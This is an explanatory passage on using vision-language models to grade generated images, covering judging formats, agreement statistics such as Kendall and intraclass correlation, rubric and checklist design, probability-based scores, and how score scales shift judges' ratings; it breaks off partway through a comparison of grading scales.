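# Using AI models to grade generated images and charts: biases, agreement with human ratings, and anchor examples

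## What a model judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

A model judge is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text, prompted or trained to grade another model's output. That output may be an image generated from a text prompt, an edited photograph, a chart or a screen of a user interface. Papers also call this VLM-as-a-judge, LVLM-as-a-judge or MLLM-as-a-judge. People use model judges because image generators produce far more than people can look at, and careful human rating is slow and expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) paid professional annotators $85 an hour and needed about 17,700 of their judgments to build three parts of a single test set. A model judge returns a judgment in seconds. How useful that judgment is depends on how closely it matches what people would have said, which can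 be measured in several ways that can give different results.

### Inputs, outputs and the three formats

The judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, is typical of current practice. It receives a description of its role, the generator's prompt, the generated image, a rubric (the written criteria and score descriptions) and a checklist for the quality being scored. It writes out its reasoning before giving scores, and the benchmark switches off random sampling so that a rerun should give the same result. A judge of edited images also needs the source image and the editing instruction. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the judge as a function that takes an instruction, an image and any further conditions and returns a rationale and a score.

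*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out three judging formats, which *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one output on its own, often with a whole number from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. In list-wise ranking, which *MLLM-as-a-Judge* calls batch ranking, it orders several outputs in one call.

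A judge needs ten calls to score ten images, 45 to compare every pair, and one to rank them all. Only scoring lets a team compare a score with one from last month or apply a pass mark. For this to work, a 4 must mean the same thing each time. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem but introduces position bias, where the judge's preference depends on the order in which it sees the outputs. Hu and colleagues therefore show every pair in both orders and count both answers, so a judge that always picks the first image gets exactly half right.

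### From embedding metrics to prompted judges

Earlier automatic metrics worked on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network turns an image or a sentence. The best known is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image–caption pairs to place matching pictures and texts close together. The score is

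2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the embedding of the caption, v is the embedding of the image, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the raw values, which generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. Hessel and colleagues made the metric to grade captions of existing images, and it was good at that. On one standard set of expert ratings it followed human opinion better than every metric that compared the caption with human-written references, and it got through about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

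Researchers then used CLIP to score how well a generated image fits its prompt. Lin (2024) explains in *VQAScore* that CLIP can ignore word order and so confuse a moon over a cow with a cow over a moon. Ku and colleagues point out that the average raw score of any decent generator falls between 0.25 and 0.35, which leaves little room to tell two generators apart. They add that people care about more than fit to the prompt, and that CLIPScore does not measure whether an edit changed more of the picture than the user asked for. LPIPS, another common metric, measures how different two images look, so it needs a second image and misses faults such as unnatural shadows.

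The next metrics, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, start from CLIP or a similar network and are trained further on people's ratings of generated images and choices between them. Other methods break the prompt into small questions and have a question-answering model answer each one from the image. Lin's VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the text of the prompt, and takes the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

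Unlike these metrics, prompted judges gave reasons for their judgments, and a user could change what they looked for by rewriting the instruction. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *RubricRM* that the preference-trained models return one number, with little clue to how they reached it. Once the underlying models improved, accuracy became another reason to use prompted judges. Hu and colleagues tested all of these approaches on the same 1,000 pairs of generated images and counted how often each picked the image that people preferred.

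| Grader | Kind | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | embedding metric | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | preference-trained | 54.0% |
| PickScore | preference-trained | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | preference-trained, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.2% |
| VQAScore | "Yes" probability, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | prompted judge | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | prompted judge | 70.5% |
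| Gemini 3 Pro | prompted judge | 74.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. The small Qwen model did no better than that when prompted, but scored about ten points higher after preference training, so prompting alone does not explain the better results. The newest general models do better because of their size and quality. Hu and colleagues also suspect that some older reward models do worse because they were trained on images from older generators. The gap has since narrowed. The judge that Kan and colleagues trained in August 2026 has only 9 billion parameters, writes its own rubric for each prompt before scoring, and reaches 72.0% on this test.

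### Where judges are used

The most visible use of model judges is in benchmarks. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests image generation from several reference pictures, computes its main leaderboard from Gemini 3 Pro's scores alone. When GPT-5.4 was the judge instead, the same three generators stayed on top and the next three changed places. In *Judge Anything*, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an arena where a judge decides matches between models, which receive Elo ratings as chess players do.

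A judge can also guide a generator, most simply by choosing among several candidate images. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose from eight candidates in a knockout tournament, the image model FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a benchmark of difficult prompts. In training, the judge's score becomes the reward that the generator learns to increase. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests judges for this role, as a source of feedback against unsafe, biased or low-quality pictures, and *Trust Your Critic* (2026) builds judges to supply rewards for image generation and editing. Errors matter more here than on a leaderboard, because the generator learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores highly.

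### Generated images versus answers about images

A model that judges generated images has to detect flaws in the image on its own, such as a sixth finger or a mislabelled axis. Much of the literature on "multimodal judges" studies a different task, in which a model answers a question about a photograph or chart and the judge grades the written answer.

Paper titles often don't make clear whether a model judged text answers or generated images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* covers text answers, even in its chart results. GPT-4V's scores there had a correlation of 0.645 with human scores, but they were for written answers about charts, so this is not evidence that GPT-4V could grade a chart's design. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several benchmarks based on text answers and only one, *MJ-Bench*, based on text-to-image generation.

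Pu and colleagues tested the same judges on both jobs. When the judges compared two text answers about an image, with ties allowed, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 73.0% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 67.5%. When they compared two images made from a text prompt, agreement fell to 52.5% and 46.5%. These are old models, and judges don't always do worse on generated images. On a harder test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on generated images (60.3%) than on reasoning about images (51.9%), GPT-5 did about equally well on both, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on reasoning (79.5% against 74.4%). So a judge's agreement with people on one job can't be assumed to hold for the other.

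### Human ratings and the human ceiling

A human rating is the score or choice that a person gives to an output. Studies usually combine a few ratings per output. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) averages three ratings per image, while *GenOlympiad* (2026), whose judge answers pass/fail questions, takes the majority answer of three people. The average of a group's ratings for one item is called its mean opinion score, a term from research on telephone and video quality. An average of three ratings is still rough. If single ratings differ from the common view with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, averages of three do so with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

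Because people disagree, a model judge shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly. The usual yardstick is the human ceiling, which is how well human raters agree with one another on the same items. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) measured it by comparing each of three annotators with the average of the other two, and found a correlation of 0.68. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.72 against the same kind of average.

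A judge can pass the "ceiling" because the ceiling is the score of one typical rater. One person's rating reflects that person's taste and lapses of attention, so a steadier grader can come closer to the average of two people than a third person does. A judge that passes the ceiling can still be wrong about some things.

The ceiling set by human agreement also depends on how the researchers chose the items. Hu and colleagues report 95.3% agreement among people on generated images, far higher than any judge reached. But they had first dropped pairs on which nine models almost all agreed, then pairs on which the human raters disagreed or had no clear preference. The first step removed cases that are easy for judges and the second removed cases that are hard for people, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary sample of images.

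The gap between how often a judge agrees with people and how often people agree with one another also looks different depending on the statistic. *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video with sound, found that its judge, Qwen3-Omni, agreed with people on 67.0% of pairs, while people agreed with one another on 71.1%. The gap looks wider in Kendall's correlation, which the next part explains, where the judge had 0.353 and people had 0.546. Part of the reason is that percentage agreement is well above zero even for a judge that guesses.

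### Order and level

Suppose people rate five images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The judge ranks the images in the same order as people do, but gives the worst one a 3 instead of a 1. Agreement statistics differ in which of these facts they reflect.

Three of them measure ranking agreement, or something close to it:

- Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the slope of the line or its height.
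- Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then takes the Pearson correlation, so any rule that keeps the order gives 1.
- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of images. It is the number of pairs that judge and humans order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the number of pairs. Variants such as tau-b correct for ties, which are frequent on a five-point scale.

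Some papers instead report the share of pairs in the right order. Without ties, this share equals (Kendall correlation + 1) / 2, so an accuracy of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.56 are the same result.

The simplest measure of absolute agreement is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. The signed bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and it shows whether the judge is generous or harsh overall. It can hide errors in opposite directions, because they cancel out in the average. The judge that Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues tested had a bias of only −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was too harsh on fit to the prompt (−0.07) and too lenient on visual flaws (+0.06).

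The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement combines order and level. It divides the variation in all the ratings into real differences between images, a steady difference between the raters (here, the people and the judge), and a remainder:

ICC = between images / (between images + between raters + remainder)

For the five images, the intraclass correlation is 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.44 + 0.31), or about 0.63. The consistency version leaves out the rater term (0.44) and gives 0.80, so papers need to state which version they report.

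Another imaginary judge uses the scale as people do but swaps the two worst images with each other and the two best with each other. A further imaginary judge gives every image a 3.

| Judge's scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.63 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 |
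| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The judge whose scores run from 3 to 5 ranks the items perfectly, but its scores are wrong. They are a point too high on average, which is score inflation, and they span two points of the scale where people's scores span four, which is score compression. Neither fault lowers any correlation except the intraclass correlation. On that measure and on mean absolute error, the judge that makes ranking mistakes does better.

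Which judge is better depends on the task. The inflated judge is perfect for picking the best of five candidates. Its two faults would also do no harm in the common form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, because those steps cancel them. It is useless as a filter with a pass mark of 3, because it passes all five images and people would pass only three. Its error happens to follow a straight line, so a simple correction can remove it.

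Correlation and exact agreement also differ for real judges. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked people and models to compare pairs of images on a five-step scale. GPT-4o's overall Pearson correlation with people was 0.461, but its Cohen's kappa was 0.176. Kappa measures exact matches beyond those expected by chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. PickScore had a higher correlation (0.498) but a lower kappa (0.164), so which of the two ranks first depends on the statistic used.

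Chen and colleagues compare list-wise rankings using the normalized Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one ranking into the other, divided by the ranking's length. It is a poor measure because it can score a small error and a large one the same. If people rank four images A, B, C, D, a judge that swaps the top two (B, A, C, D) has a distance of 0.5, and so does a judge that puts the best image last (B, C, D, A). Kendall correlation distinguishes them, giving 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second.

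All of these figures also depend on the test set. Correlations fall when the images are all about equally good. In the text-to-image part of *ImagenWorld*, the judge's correlation with people was 0.79 on pictures from SDXL, an older model of very uneven quality, and 0.39 on pictures from GPT-Image-1, almost all of which people liked. The judge's average score was within 0.01 of the human average in both cases. Mean absolute error, by contrast, can be misleadingly low when the images are similar in quality. If most images deserve a 4, a judge that always answers 4 will have a small error. *Trust Your Critic* guards against this with a test set in which human scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, so answering 3 every time gives an error of 1.2. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark for visual metaphors, calls its judge close to human raters because its errors are below 0.8 on a five-point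 scale. Errors of that size are lower than a constant answer would get on a balanced set, but might not be on a set where people's scores are close together.

Agreement figures also depend on whether scores are averaged before they are compared. *Qwen-Image-Bench* reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 between its judge and experts on creative generation, but it compares rankings of whole models, each based on the average over many images. *GenPuzzle* (2026) likewise chose Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.5 as its judge by comparing their mean absolute error on 36 averages, one for each combination of generator and puzzle track. Errors on single images largely cancel in such averages, unless they are all in the same direction. A judge can therefore rank generators almost as experts do and still be unreliable on any one image, so anyone filtering or selecting single images needs agreement figures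 for single images.

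## Deciding what the judge sees and what it is asked

How well a judge agrees with people depends on both its model and its prompt. *VIEScore*, which Ku and colleagues published in 2023 and later extended to GPT-4o, is a useful example because it prints its prompts in full and tests one of the choices behind them. Its models are old, but its prompts are still in use. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, an October 2026 audit of judges for edited images, includes VIEScore's wording as one of its test conditions.

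### The role, the instruction and the images

VIEScore's prompt begins by telling the model it is a professional digital artist. *CanvasAgent* (2026), a system that creates and edits images with a set of tools, calls its judge an expert evaluator. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), which trains image editors on a judge's scores, calls its judge only a helpful assistant. Neither VIEScore nor UniWorld-V2 reports testing its prompt without the role, so it's unclear whether the role has any effect.

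Ku and colleagues split the grading into two calls. In one, the judge sees everything the generator received and grades semantic consistency, which is how well the image matches the user's request. In the other, it sees only the finished image and grades perceptual quality, which is how natural and free of flaws the image looks.

A test with GPT-4v supports hiding the inputs when asking the judge to rate quality. On text-guided editing, the judge's quality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.43 when it saw only the edited image, and at 0.23 when it also saw the inputs. On pictures that combine several given subjects, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Ku and colleagues think the extra images confused the model. The judge may also have marked down an image's quality because the edit had failed, which is harder to do without seeing the source. A newer model may handle several images better,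 but the test is easy to repeat. The judge still needs the inputs for some criteria, such as whether an edit changed too much of a photograph.

Hiding part of the finished image can also help. *TIQA* (2026), a study of lettering in generated images, found that automatic quality graders agreed more closely with people about the lettering when the researchers masked everything else. Text often covers only a small part of the image, so the rest can dominate the score.

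CanvasAgent's judge sees the agent's own account of its work, which many prompts leave out. Under its prompt, the judge may use the account only as background and must not infer success from it. Leaving the account out would be safer, since the score is supposed to depend on the final image alone.

### Criteria and how to combine them

VIEScore divides semantic consistency and perceptual quality into sub-scores from 0 to 10. It uses the same set of sub-scores for perceptual quality in every task, but the set for semantic consistency depends on the task.

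| Task | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Image from text | follows the prompt | naturalness; absence of artifacts |
| Text-guided editing | carries out the edit; leaves the rest alone | same |
| Combining two given subjects | follows the prompt; resembles subject 1; resembles subject 2 | same |

The prompt describes what 0 and 10 mean for each sub-score, but not the scores in between. The judge must also rate the "degree of overediting", which is confusing because 10 means as little overediting as possible. A name such as "preservation of the original" would match the direction of the scale.

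The overall score is

O = √(min(α₁, …, αₘ) × min(β₁, …, βₙ))

where the α are the sub-scores for semantic consistency and the β are those for perceptual quality. Suppose a user asks for a picture of their dog wearing their hat. The judge gives 8 for following the prompt, 4 for resemblance to the dog and 9 for resemblance to the hat, then 7 for naturalness and 6 for artifacts. The minima are 4 and 6, so the overall score is √24, or about 4.9. With averages in place of the minima, it would be about 6.7.

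Taking the minimum penalizes a single serious fault and ignores strengths elsewhere. A perfect hat would not change the score, but raising the dog from 4 to 6 would bring it to 6.0. A zero on any sub-score makes the whole score zero. An image with 4 on all three consistency criteria and 6 on both quality criteria also gets 4.9, although most people would prefer the image with the good hat. Taking the minimum makes sense when every criterion is essential, as it might be for a product photograph.

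Using the minimum also lowers the overall score whenever the judge marks the lowest sub-score too harshly. If three sub-scores should all be 7 and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest will average about 6.2. Tasks with more sub-scores therefore get lower overall scores for images of the same quality, so overall scores are not comparable between tasks.

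Ku and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of images from 29 generators across seven tasks. The judges saw no scored examples, and adding one usually lowered their correlation with the human ratings.

| Grader | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater against another | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4v | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
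| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement among the humans was low. They could choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties and little detail. The gap between GPT-4o and people was larger than the task average on pictures combining several subjects, where GPT-4o reached 0.41 and people 0.59.

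Scoring each criterion separately lets a team see which of the judge's scores to trust. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark for edits whose result the model has to work out, had four people grade 200 edited images with the judge's own rubric. Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.84 with the human average on whether the edit followed from the instruction. The best candidate on visual plausibility, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached only 0.41 even though its average error was small (0.27 points), perhaps because most of the images were about equally plausible. The benchmark now uses a different judge for each of these criteria. Its correlations are probably slightly too high, because the team chose the judges on the same 200 images. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found a smaller spread with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.57 for the coherence of the content to 0.70 for fit to the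 prompt.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric can state what an image must do to earn a high score. In *CanvasAgent*, an image gets 0.9 or more out of 1 only if it satisfies every major request and almost all minor ones, with no wrong object, count or text. The rubric also requires a low score for an attractive picture of the wrong thing. These rules have much the same effect as VIEScore's minimum, but the judge weighs the criteria itself. If the judge instead gives separate sub-scores and a formula combines them, the team can change the weights later without running the judge again.

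Teams also have to choose between one rubric for everything and a rubric for each task. In *ImgEdit*, Ye, He and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier benchmark for using a different metric for each kind of edit and so missing what all edits have in common. Their own benchmark grades every edit on whether it follows the instruction, how well it is executed and whether it preserves the other details. But to filter their training data, they gave GPT-4o a rubric specific to the type of edit. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for edited satellite and aerial images, combines the two approaches. Its prompts differ for changes over time, causal changes and spatial changes, but they share a core rubric and a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores remain comparable.

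A long rubric isn't always necessary. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, asked six models to rate the creativity of 992 images from DALL-E 3. Their prompt was only a few sentences long, to match the brief instructions given to the human raters. The models' correlations with the human average ranged from 0.57 (GLM-5v Turbo) to 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash). Creativity is an overall impression, so a detailed list of conditions would probably add little. Judges also don't always follow such conditions. When the same models rated hand-drawn sketches, the prompt told them to consider the idea and not the artistic quality, yet they scored the sketches well below the human average.

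High agreement with human raters can also be misleading when they use the same rubric as the judge. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a study of image generators that look up information, gives its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, a checklist for the prompt and a rubric for the category. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with human labels on 500 images, with weaker agreement on images full of text. Because the human raters used the same checklist and rubric, the result shows that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but it doesn't test whether the rubric covers what people care about.

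*GenExam* (2025), a benchmark of exam-style drawing tasks from many subjects, has a better design, in which five experts gave each of 250 images an overall rating from 1 to 10 before they went through the scoring points, spelling, logical consistency and readability. GPT-5's combined score correlated well with the human judgments, slightly better than a score for correctness alone. CLIPScore and VQAScore did not reflect whether the drawings were correct.

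### Asking many small questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, automated the method of breaking a prompt into small questions. It has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to a yes-or-no question about whether there are three dogs and a multiple-choice question about how many there are.
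2. A second language model answers the questions from the text of the prompt. The method drops any question on which it disagrees with GPT-3.
3. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

On 800 images, this score had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The human scale suited the method because the guidelines told raters to count missing or wrong elements and ignore image quality. Across five models used to answer the questions, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.60 as accuracy on the questions rose from 76% to 85%.

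Badly written questions distort the score. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two things, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it's red. Two questions about the same fact count it twice. A model may also answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addresses these problems by splitting the prompt into single facts, asking about each fact once and skipping any question that depends on one already answered "no". On 30 prompts, experts found that 96.5% of its questions asked about a single fact and 97.5% didn't duplicate another question, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's questions.

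Whether the better questions gave better scores depended on the model answering them. With PaLI, the new questions had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP, TIFA's questions were slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44. TIFA's earlier 0.60 came from using mPLUG, but Cho and colleagues got only 0.35 with that model and TIFA's questions on the same set of prompts. Correlations from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the method has the same name.

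A skipped question can either count as a failure or drop out of the score. Suppose the prompt is "a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors" and the questions ask whether there is a motorcycle, whether it is blue, whether there are doors, whether their paint is chipped and whether the motorcycle is by the doors. If only the motorcycle is missing, the judge skips the questions about its color and position and answers "yes" to the two about the doors. The score is 0.40 if skipped questions count as failures and 0.67 if they drop out. Counting them as failures is closer to how TIFA's human raters worked, since they were instructed to treat the attributes of a missing object as missing too.

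The models that answer the questions have changed a great deal since 2023. PaLI gave the same answer as people on 73.8% of the questions that Cho and colleagues asked, but only 13.7% of those about written text, because it almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any writing. In *MDMR-Bench*, from October 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each matched the majority of five people on about 85% of 5,924 checklist decisions, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B did so on 80%. The two studies asked different questions, so the difference in their percentages isn't a direct measure of progress.

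Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common. If 85% of the correct answers were "yes", a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. For its multiple-choice questions about visual metaphors, *Blending Concepts* uses balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight, so favouring the common answer doesn't raise a judge's score.

Both ideas from 2023 remain in use. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a November 2026 paper on training image generators, evaluates them on one benchmark with single-fact questions and on another with questions that depend on earlier answers. It reports both the arithmetic and geometric means of the single-fact scores. If a judge gives three facts 0.9 and a fourth 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52. The geometric mean is a milder version of VIEScore's minimum, because one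 low score reduces it sharply but improvements elsewhere still raise it. A second model also answers the same questions, which helps show whether an apparent improvement depends on the choice of judge.

Questions drawn from the prompt leave out whatever the prompt doesn't mention. People rarely ask for a hand with five fingers, so a checklist may never cover the hand. *DynEval* (2026) shows distorted images that people rated low but that scored high on GenEval and DPG-Bench, two popular benchmarks of prompt-following. Cho and colleagues found that people disagreed on questions of taste, such as whether the art was elegant, so there was no reliable answer for a judge to match. A graded score is a better choice for taste and overall quality, and a checklist can run alongside it.

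### Reading probabilities instead of answers

VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, so two images that would both get a "yes" can score 0.95 and 0.70. In the comparison of graders described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with people more often when the researchers read its probability than when they prompted it for a judgment. The method is fast and convenient for choosing among candidate images. However, a low probability doesn't show what is wrong with the image, and some commercial services don't provide the model's probabilities.

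A single question may also be too coarse for a prompt with many parts. *DynEval* compared VQAScore with the single-fact questions of GenEval 2, a newer benchmark, on several sets of human ratings. GenEval 2's method scored higher in every comparison, by 0.09 to 0.27, though a newer answering model may explain part of the difference. Single-fact questions are also better for finding which part of a long prompt the generator got wrong.

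The same approach works for scores. Instead of taking the number that the judge writes, *UniWorld-V2* uses the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

expected score = Σ r × p(r), for r from 0 to 5

Suppose a judge gives one image a 60% chance of a score of 4, 30% of a 5 and 10% of a 3. It gives another image a 60% chance of a 4, 30% of a 3 and 10% of a 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.2 and 3.5.

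UniWorld-V2 tested several ways of getting a score from an unnamed judge. It used 800 edited images and measured how often the judge's scores ranked a pair in the same order as people did.

| What the team used as the score | Without written reasoning | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| The number the judge wrote | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| The expected score | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| The probability of "Yes" | 67.0% | not tested |

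The expected score was 14 points better than the written number. Ties probably account for some of this gap, since the written number can't rank two images that both get a 4. The "Yes" question may have done worse than the expected score because a single answer had to cover whether the model had edited the right object, met all the requirements and produced a good-looking image.

### Reasoning before the score

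Ku and colleagues intended the rationale to come before the score, but the answer format in their prompt puts the score first. A language model writes its answer in order, so the rationale came too late to affect the score. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.40 is therefore not evidence that reasoning before scoring helps. The order of the fields matters less for newer models with a separate thinking mode, such as the judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, because they reason before they write the answer.

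Evidence that reasoning improves grades for generated images is weak. In the *UniWorld-V2* test, reasoning raised the accuracy of the written number by less than two points and lowered that of the expected score by 11. *UniWorld-V2* suggests that the judge's own reasoning biases its grade and that it attends less to the image. The expected score may also suffer because, by the end of the explanation, nearly all the probability falls on one number, which removes the fine distinctions that made the score useful.

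In 2026, Orwig and Beaty got a similar result with newer models when they ran three judges on the same images with reasoning on and off. On images from DALL-E 3, reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's correlation with human ratings from 0.636 to 0.648, left GLM-5v Turbo's at 0.57, and lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 0.637 to 0.562. On hand-drawn sketches, none of the three improved. Reasoning changed individual ratings but did not bring them closer to people's. Rating creativity involves little counting or checking, so reasoning may still help a judge that has to compare an image with a long list of requirements.

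Written reasoning helps a team find out why a judge gave a score. Orwig and Beaty removed all digits from the reasoning and had another model guess the ratings from the text alone, without the image. Its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the judge's ratings. This suggests that the text contains most of the information in the rating, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the rating. A team that wants both fine-grained scores and explanations could get the score in one call without reasoning and ask for an explanation in another, for the images it plans to inspect.

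### The format of the answer

The simplest answer format for a judge is a single digit. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) uses this format to study whether the order of words in a prompt affects where things appear in the image. On 2,400 outputs with human labels in three classes, Qwen3-VL-8B reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The narrow questions probably helped agreement. *RS-RIE-Bench* asks GPT-5.1 for a reason followed by a final score.

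How a team handles answers that don't follow the format affects its results. *RS-RIE-Bench* marks an answer without a readable score as a format error, and Orwig and Beaty retried up to four times. Ku and colleagues replaced unreadable answers with random scores, which lowers the correlation of a judge that formats its answers badly, even if it judges the images well. They also dropped the cases in which GPT-4v refused to grade a picture because it seemed to show a real person. Since these cases are concentrated among realistic pictures of people, the judge was tested less on such pictures than the total number of images suggests.

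## Choosing the score scale

The choice of scale can change how an AI model judges an image, so a team can't safely pick any scale and convert the scores later. The model generates a number as it generates any other word, by picking a likely continuation of the text, rather than by first measuring quality and then expressing it on the requested scale. Some numbers are more likely than others regardless of the image, and a new scale changes which numbers are available. An image that gets 3 out of 5 may therefore not get 6 out of 10, even though the fractions are equal.

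### How judges use a range of numbers

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on text answers. The study kept the judge, criteria and answers the same, tried thirteen score ranges, and converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on a scale from 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Ten points is half a step on a whole-number scale from 0 to 5, so rounding can't explain the larger differences, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points averaged 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and 19.9% for tasks that need more judgment, such as grading writing. Judging how an image looks is probably closer to the second group.

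The score range can change a judge's ratings, even after they are converted to a 100-point scale. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the full 5 in 78.9% of cases. The judge seems to have kept using a round number near the top, even when that number was not the maximum. Familiar ranges also gave different results. On a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 on the scale from 0 to 10.

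Stronger judges usually scored more consistently across scales. Kim and colleagues found that 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores differed by more than 10 points between a scale from 0 to 5 and one from 0.74 to 1.48, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The study has no human scores, so it can't show which range is most accurate.

Models favour certain numbers, which also limits how much detail a long scale can add. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked to rate summaries from 1 to 100, mostly used a few values such as 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at other round numbers. The favoured numbers differ between models. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) had five text models produce random numbers, and some leaned towards the highest numbers while others leaned towards 1. Adding a description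 of the grading task to the prompt also changed the pattern.

Image judges also tend to use only a few points on the scale. In *Q-Bench+*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked two early models, Shikra and LLaVA-v1, to score image quality from 1 to 5. Of the scores, 84% were 5s, 9% were 1s, 5% were 3s, and 2s and 4s were each under 1%. At those rates, two images picked at random would get the same score about 72% of the time.

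Scores can also bunch elsewhere on the scale. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o rated the similarity of pairs of rocks from 1 to 9, and its ratings were lower than people's. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier work in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. A team therefore has to plot its own judge's scores to see which levels the judge uses.

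The rock study also tried instructing GPT-4o to use the full range and place most ratings near the middle. This can make the distribution of scores more like that of human scores without making any single score more accurate, so a team that tries it should also check agreement with human ratings on individual images.

### Three ranges compared with human scores

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled comparison with people, though it tested text, not images. The six AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student used all three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. Both people and AI judges could give fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score.

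For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the judges' scores separately, then compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. They also report the mean absolute error as a share of the scale's range. The columns for agreement among people and among judges show how reliable each group's average was.

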